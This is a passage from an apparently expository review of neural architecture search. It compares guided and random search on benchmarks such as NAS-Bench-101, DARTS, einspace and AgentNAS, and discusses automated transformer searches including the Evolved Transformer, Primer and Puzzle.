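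The gains over random designs were small and inconsistent. The searched designs beat the average random design in 27 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, and the mean improvement over all 40 was about 0.14 per cent. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, StacNAS improved accuracy by 2.87 per cent while ENAS lowered it by 3.44 per cent. Only PDARTS, a variant of DARTS, beat the average random design on all five datasets. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci suggest that the methods did better on CIFAR-10 than on the other datasets because researchers had tuned their settings on it.

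The formula can make a useful gain look trivial when accuracy is already high. DARTS improved on the average design by 0.32 per cent on CIFAR-10, which removed roughly a tenth of the remaining errors. But the average design is easier to beat than the best of 60, so random search would have closed some of even these small gaps.

Training methods affected accuracy much more than architecture search did. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci took eight random designs from the DARTS space and trained each in ten ways, from a plain method to one with every common trick. The tricks included blanking out or distorting parts of the training images, randomly disabling paths through the network, adding a temporary second output, widening the layers and training for 1,500 passes instead of 600. Together they raised accuracy by more than three points, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69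 points. With all the tricks, the best of the eight designs reached 98.15 per cent, only 0.25 points below the record at the time. ResNet-50 benefited similarly.

Training details can also affect accuracy more than picking the best of hundreds of designs does. The 214 random designs had an average error of 2.97 per cent, slightly lower than the 3.03 per cent that Li and Talwalkar obtained from the best of more than 700 designs in essentially the same space. Published accuracies from different laboratories are therefore weak evidence of which search is better, unless the researchers retrain the designs under the same conditions.

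### Where guided search wins

In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) objected that most of the negative results came from small datasets and restricted search spaces. They tested TuNAS, a reinforcement-learning search with weight sharing, on ImageNet in three search spaces of networks for phones. TuNAS warms up the shared weights before the controller starts learning, which addresses part of the problem that Yu and colleagues had identified. They limited random search to designs within one millisecond of the required running time, so it did not waste trials on networks that were too slow. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent. The reference is the best earlier network for each space, retrained in the same way.

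| Designs in the space | One random design | Best of 50 | Best of 250 | TuNAS | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10²¹ | 74.1 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| About 10²⁸ | 72.1 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| About 10⁴³ | 71.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.5 |

TuNAS beat random search in every space, although the 50 random designs used two to three times as much computation. Its lead grew from about one point in the smallest space to two in the largest. The larger spaces contained a higher proportion of poor designs, as the falling average shows. Their size alone does not explain the growing lead, because size does not enter the best-of-N formula. Increasing the random draws from 50 to 250 added at most 0.3 points.

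Bender and colleagues repeated each complete search five times, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But TuNAS only matched the reference networks, which earlier researchers and their programs had already found, and did not noticeably improve on them. Even matching them took a good search in these spaces. TuNAS was mostly tuning, since it chose filter sizes, layer widths and whether to use a known component.

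Guided search has also beaten random search in other studies. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) searched for networks that label every pixel of an image, and 20 designs from a trained controller reliably scored higher than 20 random ones. Scores from the search also predicted fairly well how designs ranked after longer training. *Searching Efficient Deep Architectures for Radar Target Detection using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) compares random search with four methods that build a network one choice at a time and use random completions to judge each choice. The best of the four reached a test loss of 0.54 (lower is better), against 0.88 for random search and 0.57 for a hand-designed network with more than twice as many weights. The other three also beat random search but did worse than the hand-designed network.

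Random search does worst where working designs are rare. The search space in *einspace* (Ericsson and colleagues, 2024) is built from fundamental operations instead of ready-made blocks. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) lists results from this space for three classification tasks. On a task with four classes, a thousand random draws gave an error of 69 per cent, little better than guessing, while evolution reached 37 per cent. On a language task, the error was 13 per cent for random search and 2 per cent for evolution. On the third task, predicting the results of chess games, the two were almost level at about 38 per cent. However, evolution started from networks that people had designed, so these gaps reflect both the search strategy and a good starting point. Random search also did badly in AutoML-Zero, a search for whole learning algorithms.

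Guided searches are also less dependable in sparse spaces. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026) extended einspace to models that predict the next item in a sequence, and ran evolution from scratch three times with 1,000 candidates each. The resulting designs averaged 84, 66 and 65 per cent on six small tasks, compared with 88 per cent for the transformer and 84 for Mamba, another hand-designed model. One of the three searches therefore produced a competitive design. The main results include no random-search baseline, so it is unclear from them how much evolution contributed beyond what 1,000 random attempts would have achieved.

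### What a tie with random search means

"Random search is competitive" is a weaker claim than "search finds nothing", because random search is itself a search and can use hundreds of trials to find a design clearly better than average. Even when the two methods tie, the space may contain better designs. In the collection of 423,000 networks, the most accurate design scored 95.06 per cent, while the best that ENAS or NAO found scored 94.11, even with true accuracies to learn from.

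A guided search may also reach the same accuracy sooner. Li and Talwalkar propose reporting how much more computation random search would need to match it. By the 3/p rule, a strategy that reliably reaches the top 0.1 per cent of designs replaces about 3,000 random draws, even if the resulting network is only a few tenths of a point more accurate. Saving that computation matters when each trial takes hours of training, but it is not evidence of a more inventive design.

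A system by Jeong, Kim and Kim provides a recent test of these ideas. A language model designs a network for a given task and then divides it into as many as 20 slots, each with up to eight alternative modules. An ordinary search then looks for the best combination. Evolution and random search each did better on three of six tasks. On the four-class task, random search had an error of 11 per cent after 160 draws from this space, compared with 69 per cent after a thousand draws from einspace. The language model also chose the training settings, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Even so, the random draws did well mainly because the language model had already filled the space with good modules, much as people had done for the earlier searches.

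A random draw is in effect a long jump. If random draws succeed about as often as guided search, good designs are so common that finding one takes no special insight. A strategy that clearly beats random search has exploited some regularity in the space, but it could have done so through many small improvements, as TuNAS could by adjusting layer widths. The random-search baseline therefore measures how much the strategy contributed, but not how far the result lies from earlier designs. The same distinction applies to code evolution.

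## What the human-designed search space contributes

When random draws from a search space do nearly as well as a guided search, the people who designed the space deserve much of the credit. To find out how much, some studies mapped a small space completely, worked out which parts of a cell affect accuracy, or replaced the search with hand-written rules. More recent work lets programs search much wider spaces, or has a language model write the space.

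### A completely mapped space

Yu and colleagues used NAS-Bench-101, a collection of about 423,000 image networks, in their tests. In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained every network in the collection on CIFAR-10, three times at each of four training lengths. The roughly five million training runs took more than 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

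The networks differ only in their cell, which each network repeats nine times within a fixed frame. A cell has up to five operations between its input and output, linked by at most nine connections. Each operation is a convolution three pixels wide, a convolution one pixel wide, or max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch. With 21 possible connections and five operations to choose, there are 2²¹ × 3⁵, or about 510 million, possible descriptions of a cell. Most of these are invalid or produce the same network as another description. Ying and colleagues chose limits that would still allow cells like those of ResNet and Inception.

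More than half of the networks classify over 90 per cent of the test images correctly. The best network averages 94.32 per cent, compared with 93.12 for the ResNet-like cell and 92.95 for the Inception-like one. So even an exhaustive search finds a network that makes only about a sixth fewer errors than the better human design.

Ying and colleagues also measured how quickly similarity in accuracy declines with distance, counted in edits. One edit changes an operation, or adds or removes a connection. They took a long random walk through the space and compared the accuracies of networks at different distances along it. Close neighbours have similar accuracies, but beyond about six edits the correlation is indistinguishable from noise. The region around the best network is also about six edits wide. Twelve networks are statistically tied for the highest accuracy, and 35 per cent of all descriptions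 lie within six edits of one of them.

A random draw hits one of those twelve about once in 50,000 tries, so by the 3/p rule, random search would need about 150,000 draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A search that moves towards more accurate designs has a much easier task. Over 500 runs, ageing evolution and two other guided methods reached random search's final accuracy about five times sooner, and then kept improving.

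The slope is probably gentle in part because of how Ying and colleagues built the space. Their program adds together the inputs to each operation, places the results that reach the output side by side, and adjusts the number of channels to fit, so almost any wiring that connects the input to the output gives a network that runs. In the example of the workshop converting from inch to metric threads, this is like supplying an adaptor for every mismatched nut and bolt, so that half-converted machines also work.

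### Hill climbing and noise

The simplest way to use such a slope is hill climbing, also called local search. The program starts from a random design, trains all its neighbours, moves to the best one, and repeats until no neighbour is better. If it has computation left, it starts again elsewhere. *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (White, Nolen and Savani, 2020) compared variants of this method with random search, ageing evolution and two forms of Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next design. Each method could evaluate 300 networks, and the paper averaged results over 200 runs.

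Hill climbing did about as well as Bayesian optimization on NAS-Bench-101 with the usual noisy scores. When White and colleagues removed much of the noise by averaging each network's three training runs, hill climbing beat all the other methods. They found the same pattern in the much larger DARTS space. An earlier study had concluded that hill climbing performed poorly because of the many local optima, but its runs stopped at the first local optimum instead of restarting.

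Noise therefore seems to hurt hill climbing more than size does, although the evidence from the larger space is weaker. Nobody can train 10¹⁸ networks, so the benchmark for that space predicts accuracies with a statistical model fitted to more than 50,000 real results. White and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging several such predictions, which may also have smoothed away some real peaks.

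A third benchmark, NAS-Bench-201, is small enough that White and colleagues could start a hill climb from every network in it. Its cell has six connections with five options each, which makes 15,625 networks, each with 24 neighbours.

| Scores used | Local optima | Average steps per climb | Climbs that reached the best network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three training runs | 21 | 5.4 | 47.4 |
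| One training run | 55 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Random numbers | 616 | 2.6 | 0.7 |

The last row agrees with the 1/(D + 1) formula for a completely rugged landscape, which predicts 15,625/25 = 625 local optima. The real landscape has about a thirtieth as many. Noise adds false local optima, because a network that was lucky in training looks better than its neighbours, and an unlucky one can hide a path to better networks. With the averaged scores, at least one of five climbs from random starting points would reach the best network about 96 per cent of the time.

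Most climbs in this space consist of a few single edits, each improving the design, and nearly half end at the best design. A program therefore does not need a non-local jump to find an excellent network here. The same is probably true of much of the DARTS space, which researchers used far more often.

### Two rules in place of a search

Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022), in *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-Based Neural Architecture Search*, looked at what the good designs in the DARTS space have in common. By their count, almost 80 per cent of the previous year's papers on new search methods at three leading conferences used this space or a close relative for at least some of their main results. Random sampling and more than ten search methods had produced the 50,000 designs used to build the prediction model, and they studied the best 5 per cent of these. For every operation in a cell,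 they estimated how much replacing it or rerouting its input would change accuracy on average.

Most operations hardly affected accuracy in the DARTS networks that Wan and colleagues tested. Each network has 16 operations, eight in the normal cell and eight in the reduction cell. The researchers took 30 good designs and switched off operations one after another, starting with the least important and retraining the network each time. On average, they had to switch off six before accuracy fell significantly. They could also replace the reduction cell with a copy of the normal cell without a significant loss of accuracy. Searching for a separate reduction cell multiplies the number of designs by about a billion, so much of the variety in the search space makes almost no difference to accuracy.

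The parts that did matter were familiar from hand-designed networks. A ResNet-style skip connection carried an input of the cell past a convolution in 98.5 per cent of the good designs, compared with about half of random designs. The other important operations were mostly separable convolutions, which Xception had combined with skip connections in 2017.

Wan and colleagues then drew cells at random under two constraints:

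1. The normal cell must contain residual links, made by connecting both of its inputs to the first internal node with skip connections.
2. Every other operation must be a separable convolution, three or five pixels wide.

Wan and colleagues drew 100 such designs. Fewer than 1 per cent of the 50,000 earlier designs were better than the average of this group, and about 5 per cent were better than its worst member. These figures rest on predicted accuracies for small networks, but 30 designs that they trained also varied little. The two they trained at full size had errors of 2.27 and 2.29 per cent on CIFAR-10. Nine published designs from search methods, retrained in the same way, had errors from 2.27 to 2.92 per cent. On ImageNet, the two random designs had errors of 24.4 and 23.9 per cent, which matched the best published results from this search space, though the random designs had slightly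 more weights.

They also edited the nine published designs to obey the rules. Each design needed at most four changes to its normal cell, and they used a copy of that cell as its reduction cell. Error fell by up to 0.44 points in six designs and rose by at most 0.04 points in the other three, so the complicated parts of these designs had evidently contributed little to their accuracy.

The random draws benefited from a great deal of earlier searching, because Wan and colleagues found the rules by analysing thousands of trained networks. But they could recover most of their findings from as few as 200. The results also do not rule out good, unfamiliar designs in the space, although Wan and colleagues doubt that there are any.

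### Random wiring and RegNet

Meanwhile, two groups at Facebook AI Research tried to avoid searching for a single best network. In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) generated the wiring with standard random-graph models. One of these, the Watts–Strogatz model, places the nodes in a ring, links each to its nearest neighbours, and then randomly reroutes some links. Every node adds up its inputs with adjustable weights and applies the same separable convolution.

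Xie and colleagues trained five randomly wired networks from their best recipe for generating graphs and reported the average accuracy rather than the best result. At a size suitable for phones, the networks averaged 74.7 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 74.0 for the small NASNet and 75.7 for the best AmoebaNet of that size. Random wiring came close to wiring that had taken thousands of GPU-days to find. People still chose the operation, the division into stages and the recipe for the graphs, and Xie and colleagues argue that such choices strongly constrain ordinary architecture searches too.

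Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, improved a whole design space by hand. They began with a space of about 10¹⁸ four-stage convolutional networks, in which each stage had its own number of blocks, width and block settings. To assess a version of the space, they drew 500 networks from it, trained each one briefly, and plotted the distribution of errors. They then simplified the space, drew again, and kept the simplification if the distribution was no worse.

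In this way they found that all stages could share the same block settings and that later stages should be wider. They also noticed that the widths of good networks roughly followed a straight line,

u_j = w₀ + w_a · j,

where u_j is the width of block j, w₀ is the starting width and w_a is the increase per block. Rounding these widths to a few distinct values gives the stages. The final space, RegNet, needs only six numbers to describe a network. Radosavovic and colleagues report that its networks outperformed EfficientNet under comparable training and ran up to five times faster on GPUs. The computer supplied the samples here, and people looked at the plots and wrote the rules.

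### Wider spaces and the human starting point

Widening a narrow search space could leave more to discover. The einspace project of Ericsson and colleagues describes networks with a grammar, a set of rules for expanding a symbol into operations, branches and further symbols. The rules can express convolutional networks, transformers and many designs nobody has tried. Jeong and colleagues point out that using a grammar moves the manual work from designing networks to designing the grammar.

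Evolution in einspace clearly beat random search on some tasks, but it started from networks that people had designed. Jeong and colleagues collected results that let us separate the effect of evolution from that of the starting networks. The table gives test errors in per cent. In the tile task, a network is given four small photographs arranged in a square and outputs the number of different classes they contain. In the word task, it identifies the language of short words encoded as images. The last column shows the average error over these two tasks and five others.

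| Method | Designs tried | Tile task | Word task | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no search | 1 | 52.9 | 7.8 | 26.2 |
| einspace, random search | 1,000 | 69.1 | 13.0 | 39.8 |
| einspace, evolution from scratch | 1,000 | 69.1 | 11.9 | 35.3 |
| einspace, evolution from ResNet-18 | 500 | 39.4 | 3.2 | 19.9 |

Evolution from scratch beat random search on three of the seven tasks and beat plain ResNet-18, which people designed in 2015, on two. It was no better than random search on the tile task and only slightly better on the word task. When evolution started from ResNet-18, it improved on that network in all seven tasks with half as many trials. The search was therefore useful mostly for improving a design that already worked. In these wide-space results, nearly all of evolution's advantage over random search on the tile and word tasks came from the human starting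 point.

Random search in the old DARTS space had an average error of 17.6 per cent on the same tasks, lower than any einspace method in the table. Most of that lead comes from the tile task, where its error was 9.3 per cent. Different groups also ran the two sets of experiments, with different training settings. Still, the wider einspace did not make up for losing the narrow, well-chosen DARTS space.

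Týbl and Neumann (2025), in *Universal Neural Architecture Space*, describe UniNAS, a search space only partly fixed by people. It covers convolutional networks, transformers and mixtures of the two. A block can be any graph built from 27 elementary operations, as long as their dimensions match, and each block in a network can be different. People set the rest of the layout in advance, including the four stages, the number of blocks in each and their widths.

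The operations also carry a good deal of human knowledge. The central part of a transformer is self-attention, in which every position in the input draws information from the others according to how well they match. UniNAS contains one operation that computes the matches,

m(p, q) = (1/√C) Σ_c x_c(p) · y_c(q),

and another that uses them to mix information,

z_c(p) = Σ_q m(p, q) · y_c(q).

Here p and q are positions in the image, and c runs over the C channels. Adding a softmax between the two steps, to turn the match scores into weights that sum to 1, gives self-attention. The search space already contains these operations, so the search only has to combine them.

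The search adds and removes operations at random and keeps the 64 networks with the best estimated performance. It estimates performance without training the networks, using a formula that measures how sensitive a network is to changes in its weights and gives higher scores to networks in which this sensitivity is spread evenly. The search took 12 hours on one GPU.

Týbl and Neumann trained the winner, UniNAS-A, and four hand-designed networks of similar size in the same way. On ImageNet, UniNAS-A classified 81.15 per cent of images correctly. A vision transformer reached 80.64 per cent, CoAtNet (a hand-designed mixture of convolution and attention) 80.58, EfficientNet 80.52 and ResNet 75.19. The lead was larger when the networks had to label every pixel of an image, where UniNAS-A scored 45.6 and CoAtNet 42.4.

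This is better evidence than most early searches offered, because the training was identical and the gain carried over to other tasks. But the half-point lead on ImageNet depends on which training-free formula guides the search. Three other formulas led to networks with 80.39, 80.48 and 80.85 per cent accuracy, two of them below the vision transformer. Týbl and Neumann also rescaled the hand-designed networks to a common number of stages and blocks, which may not have suited them all. Without a comparison with random networks from the same space, it is unclear how much the search itself contributed.

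UniNAS-A is also close to earlier designs. Týbl and Neumann observe that its structure resembles two parallel copies of self-attention with some operations added or removed. That makes it a recombination, and the search probably reached it in small steps, since it changes one operation or one matched group at a time.

### A space written by a language model

In AgentNAS, the system mentioned earlier that Jeong and colleagues published in July 2026, a language model writes a space of slots and alternative modules. The model first proposes complete networks with their training settings, is given their scores and proposes more, up to 160 in total. The best network becomes the basis for the slots, and an ordinary evolutionary search then tries up to 160 combinations of modules.

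AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from sound recordings to protein structure. The published competitors included networks that experts had designed for a particular task. The language model's best designs beat all the competitors on ten tasks before any evolution. The 17 runs cost less than $1,000 in total for language-model fees and rented GPUs.

Jeong and colleagues also ran parts of the system separately. The tile task shows the differences most clearly.

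| Procedure | Designs tried | Error on the tile task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| einspace, evolution from ResNet-18 | 500 | 39.4 |
| Language model writes a space around ResNet-18, then evolution | 160 | 22.0 |
| Language model designs the network, no evolution | 160 | 11.2 |
| Language model designs the network and the space, then evolution | 320 | 8.5 |

Jeong and colleagues made the same comparison on five tasks, starting from the hand-designed networks ResNet-18 on three and WideResNet on two. The search space that the language model wrote around the starting network gave clearly better results than einspace on two tasks and slightly worse results on the other three. Letting the model design the starting network as well helped much more. Evolution then made a smaller contribution. Over ten repetitions on each of six tasks, it significantly improved the results on three, by 1.25 to 2.21 points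 on average, while the average got slightly worse on the other three.

Training settings explain only part of the gain. When Jeong and colleagues kept the model's first network for the tile task and let the model adjust only the settings, 160 attempts lowered the error from 69.6 to 57.2 per cent. When the model could also change the network, the error fell to 11.2 per cent. When they retrained the final networks with the settings from the einspace experiments, the networks still beat einspace on four of six tasks. But an older search in the DARTS space had reached 7.7 per cent on the tile task, slightly better than AgentNAS.

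The language model supplied much of the knowledge that people had previously built into a search space by hand. Jeong and colleagues sorted 41 of its starting designs into ten existing families, the largest being convolutional networks with skip connections. For a fluid-flow task, three different models all proposed a Fourier neural operator, a type of network that people had invented for the kind of equations involved. Perhaps the most unusual design was a network for predicting the results of chess games, which had a separate branch for each type of piece. It was closely fitted to its problem, but an engineer could have designed it from known parts.

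The model sometimes did well without recognising the problem. On seven tasks it received only the data, the required output format and a placeholder name, and it identified the subject correctly only for chess. It still had the best results on three of the seven, including the word task. When it was told the subject, its error fell from 2.4 to 0.9 per cent on a task that involves adding digits and from 3.5 to 1.0 per cent on one that involves multiplying them, but rose from 31.4 to 35.3 per cent on chess. In the logs, the model explored the data less when it knew the subject, but these were single runs, and the difference on chess could easily be chance.

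People still shaped the search space through their instructions to the language model, which specify how many slots and alternatives to write, recommend components such as self-attention and squeeze-and-excitation, and suggest special operations for sound and other signals. A capable model is also necessary. A smaller model, Qwen3.6, wrote defective alternatives for the word task, and evolution increased a design's error from 2.4 per cent to 52.9 per cent.

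The size of the pieces also affected the results. In an early experiment, giving every operation its own slot produced up to 10⁹⁰ combinations. Jeong and colleagues therefore added a step that groups operations into modules before the language model writes the alternatives. Without this step, the best new design on the tile task had an error of 14.8 per cent, worse than the starting network's 11.2 per cent. With it, the error fell to 8.5 per cent. One edit in this notation can replace a whole stage of a network. The evolutionary search can make such large changes successfully because the language model has already designed each module to work as a unit.

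## Searches for better language-model architectures: the Evolved Transformer, Primer and hybrid models

Most of the searches described so far were for image networks. Automated searches for language models have mostly started from the human-designed transformer and modified it. The early ones were aimed at making training more efficient, while many recent ones are aimed at making trained models run more efficiently.

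### A human design from the first years of architecture search

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer has two parts. In self-attention, every token produces a query q, a key k and a value v by multiplying its current numbers by three learned matrices (the projections). Token t then collects a weighted average of the values,

z_t = Σ_s a_ts · v_s, where a_ts = softmax_s(q_t · k_s / √d).

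Here d is the length of a query, and the numbers a_ts are the attention shares. The other part, the feed-forward network, handles each token separately. It widens the token's list of numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and narrows the list again:

FFN(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x), where ReLU(u) = max(0, u).

The original Transformer was built for translation, with an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that generates the translation. Most language models today use only the decoder.

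*Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer in 2017, the year after Zoph and Le published their search. The larger version scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the best earlier systems, after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. The transformer has no loop that feeds it one word at a time, as a recurrent network does. Zoph and Le's search could not have found it, because their controller could change the recurrent cell but not the loop around it.

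The transformer was largely a recombination of existing parts. Recurrent translation models already used attention as a supplement to recurrence, and skip connections came from image networks. But the transformer's designers removed recurrence, which researchers had treated as the core of a language network, and used attention in its place. This was a much larger change than swapping one layer for another.

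### The Evolved Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used evolution to look for a better version of the transformer. Its search space resembles NASNet's, with a cell of six blocks for the encoder and one of eight for the decoder. The search also chooses a normalization and an activation (a simple function such as ReLU) for each of a block's two inputs, and the available layers include both convolutions and attention. Each design takes 156 choices, which gives about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ possibilities. David So and his colleagues wanted to start from the transformer, so they made sure the space could express it exactly.

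The search copied good designs and changed each choice with a probability of 2.5 per cent, or about four choices per copy. No quicker substitute task ranked the designs reliably, so every candidate trained on the full translation data, where a complete run takes ten hours. To save computation, the program kept training only the candidates that beat the current average. In the main search, more than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates did not pass the first such check.

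To test the effect of the human starting point, So, Liang and Le also ran a smaller search three times from copies of the transformer and three times from random designs, with 6,000 candidates in each run. The best designs had an average perplexity of 4.50 with the transformer start and 5.23 with the random start, where lower is better. The unmodified transformer scored 4.75. The searches that started from random designs therefore did worse on average than a design that people had already found and that was in the same search space.

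The winning design, the Evolved Transformer, keeps the upper part of each cell almost unchanged and adds wide separable convolutions in parallel branches to the lower part. It also uses gated linear units, which multiply one signal by another, and the swish activation. Google Research's *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* notes that the branched convolutions arose independently in the encoder and the decoder, which suggests that they were not just a chance result in one lineage. All these components came from earlier work, and QANet, a hand-designed network, had already combined separable convolutions with self-attention.

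The table gives BLEU scores for English-to-German translation, averaged over at least ten training runs per model.

| Weights, transformer / evolved (millions) | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 / 7.2 | 21.3 | 22.0 | 0.7 |
| 45.8 / 47.9 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 0.4 |
| 61.1 / 64.1 | 27.7 | 28.2 | 0.5 |
| 124.8 / 131.2 | 28.5 | 28.9 | 0.4 |
| 210.4 / 221.7 | 28.8 | 29.0 | 0.2 |

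The gain was smallest in the largest model, where So, Liang and Le suspected overfitting. They found that making the network deeper instead of wider restored some of the advantage. With further adjustments, a large version set a record of 29.8 BLEU, but a hand-designed model had already reached 29.7. *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports 29.7 for a network of similar size found by random search among parts of a larger transformer. This result makes the record look less impressive, although it is not a matched baseline because the training differed.

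### Changes that fail in other people's code

The Evolved Transformer was one of many proposed improvements to the transformer, most of which people designed. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt several dozen of them in the codebase behind Google's T5 language model. They kept the training settings fixed and gave most variants about the same number of weights or arithmetic operations as the baseline. Most of the changes did not help. Most of the changes that did were minor, such as a different activation or normalization, or made the network bigger or slower, or came from researchers who had worked in that codebase.

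Fixed settings could have put some designs at a disadvantage. Narang and colleagues tested this by trying 25 configurations of one of them, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on the team's first attempt, and the best still had a loss of 2.265, compared with 2.182 for the plain transformer (lower is better). Errors in reimplementing the designs could also have hurt their results. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

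In this test the Evolved Transformer no longer had a clear advantage. Its final loss was 1.863, against 1.838 for the plain transformer, and the two nearly tied on translation, with 26.58 and 26.62 BLEU. It did better on a set of language-understanding tasks and on question answering, but much worse on summarization. It also ran about 12 per cent slower, although it needed fewer arithmetic operations.

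The speed problem arose because the original search compared candidates after the same number of training steps, which did not penalise designs that took longer per step. In a later comparison on web text that measured computation instead, the Evolved Transformer needed between 2 and 12 per cent more computation than the plain transformer to reach the same quality.

### Primer

That comparison comes from So, Mańke and colleagues (2021), in *Primer*, a second search by some of the same researchers. They gave every candidate the same training time on the same chips, so a slower design had to learn more from each step to win. They also replaced the ready-made layers with 39 low-level operations, such as adding, squaring, taking a maximum and multiplying matrices. Each candidate is a short program made from these operations. Self-attention is not one of them, but a program can build it.

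Such a space contains very few working designs. Seventy-eight per cent of random programs as long as the transformer's became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. For this reason, So and colleagues again filled the starting population with copies of the transformer. They divided its program into subprograms that match human concepts, such as self-attention, ReLU and normalization. Each new candidate differed from its parent by one mutation, such as an inserted or deleted instruction. They tried about 25,000 programs and retrained the best 100.

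Most of the improvement came from two changes. One squares the output of the ReLU:

FFN(x) = W₂ · (max(0, W₁x))².

If W₁x contains the numbers −1, 0.5 and 3, ReLU gives 0, 0.5 and 3, while squared ReLU gives 0, 0.25 and 9. Strong signals grow relative to weak ones. The other change adds a small convolution after the projections that produce the queries, keys and values. For each channel c of a query,

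q′_t,c = w₀,c · q_t,c + w₁,c · q_(t−1),c + w₂,c · q_(t−2),c,

and likewise for keys and values. Each token's query then also includes some information from the two tokens before it.

Some of the other changes the search produced helped only in certain conditions. Sharing weights between queries and keys usually hurt, and multiplying the hidden numbers by −1.12 made no difference. Afterwards, So and colleagues sorted these out themselves by adding each change to a plain transformer and removing each from Primer. They did this in two codebases to avoid the transfer problem that Narang and colleagues had described. They recommended only the two changes above, as a simplified design called Primer-EZ. They also tested the results in a third codebase, on other datasets and chips, and with default training settings.

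The largest reduction in computation So and colleagues report is a factor of 4.2, for a model with 537 million weights, but this figure depends heavily on the comparison. The table shows how many hours of computation on one TPU chip each design needed to reach a given perplexity on web text.

| Design | Hours to reach 13.25 | Hours to reach 12.69 |
|---|---|---|
| Original T5 | 15,700 | not reached |
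| T5 with published improvements | 4,600 | 16,500 |
| Primer | 3,800 | 8,300 |

The published improvements were a simpler normalization and a gated feed-forward network that uses swish. They already cut the computation needed to reach a perplexity of 13.25 by a factor of 3.4, and Primer saved only another 17 per cent. To reach the lower perplexity of 12.69, Primer needed about half as much computation as the improved T5. The saving grows because a model of fixed size improves more and more slowly as it trains, so closing even a small gap in quality takes much more training. So and colleagues warn that researchers can inflate such ratios by training the baseline longer than necessary, so they copied T5's published training schedule.

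In a larger test with 1.9 billion weights, Primer matched an ordinary transformer on 27 language tasks with a third of the training computation. That baseline lacked the gated feed-forward network, so the result probably overstates Primer's advantage over the best designs of the time. Primer's changes also helped encoder-decoder models less, only equalling the published improvements. Still, the search used less computation than it saved. So and colleagues estimated that it used about 7 per cent of the computation needed to train the 1.9-billion-weight baseline once.

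Squared ReLU comes closest to a new component in these searches. Mathematicians and physicists had studied such functions in other networks, but So and colleagues knew of no earlier use that had helped a transformer. Yet it was a very small step, adding a single "square" instruction after the "maximum" instruction that computes ReLU. The transformer's program has 37 instructions, so trying each of the 39 operations at every position would take only about 1,500 programs, ignoring the choice of inputs. The convolution was also a small step, since the search apparently inserted it once, in a subprogram that queries, keys and values share. Each change helps when added alone to an ordinary transformer, so neither required a non-local jump.

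Squared ReLU, which one automated search found, is now part of the starting design for another. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) lists it as the activation inherited from autoresearch, a 2026 system in which a language model repeatedly edits a training script.

A recent study gives squared ReLU modest support. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) updated the study by Narang and colleagues by testing 19 newer changes in models with 1.2 billion weights. Squared ReLU averaged 48.8 per cent on 12 language tests, compared with 48.3 per cent for a baseline with the gated feed-forward network. That gain was not significant after a correction for the number of changes tested. With 3 billion weights, the scores were 50.8 and 49.9 per cent, but each came from a single training run. Only two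 of the 19 changes passed the corrected test, and one of those failed to train at the larger size in all three attempts.

### Puzzle and other ways to shrink a trained model

Running a large language model for many users can cost more than training it, so recent searches often begin with a finished model. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta had already trained. Their method, developed at the chip company NVIDIA, keeps the order of its 80 layers and the size of the data passing between them. For each layer it offers six versions of attention and nine of the feed-forward network:

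- Attention can have eight, four, two or one sets of keys and values. A single matrix multiplication can also replace it, or the model can skip it.
- The feed-forward network can have its full width or one of six smaller widths, down to about 10 per cent. It too can become a single matrix multiplication or disappear.

This gives 54 combinations per layer and about 10¹³⁸ models. Puzzle never has to train complete candidates to choose among them. It first trains each alternative part to imitate the original part in the same place. It then puts one alternative at a time into the original model and measures how much the model's predictions change. If s(i, j) is the change caused by option j in layer i, the program looks for the choices j₁, …, j₈₀ that minimize

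s(1, j₁) + s(2, j₂) + … + s(80, j₈₀)

while staying within limits on memory and running time. A standard optimization program finds a good solution in seconds. Finally, the assembled model trains as a whole on 45 billion tokens, compared with more than 15 trillion for the original.

The resulting model, Nemotron-51B, fits on a single GPU and produces 2.17 times as much text per second as the original. It keeps 98.4 per cent of the original's accuracy on average. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 80.2 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent for the original.

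Adding up the damage from each replacement assumes that the replacements don't affect one another. A set of changes that works only in combination therefore scores no better than its separate parts. For this model the assumption was good enough. Before the final training, the assembled model averaged 82.6 points on two tests, compared with 85.5 for the original, and the final training raised it to 85.1. But the method can only simplify a design that people supplied, because the options are all originals, smaller versions, simple substitutes or deletions. Most of this is tuning, even though the finished network is irregular and differs from the original in many layers at once.

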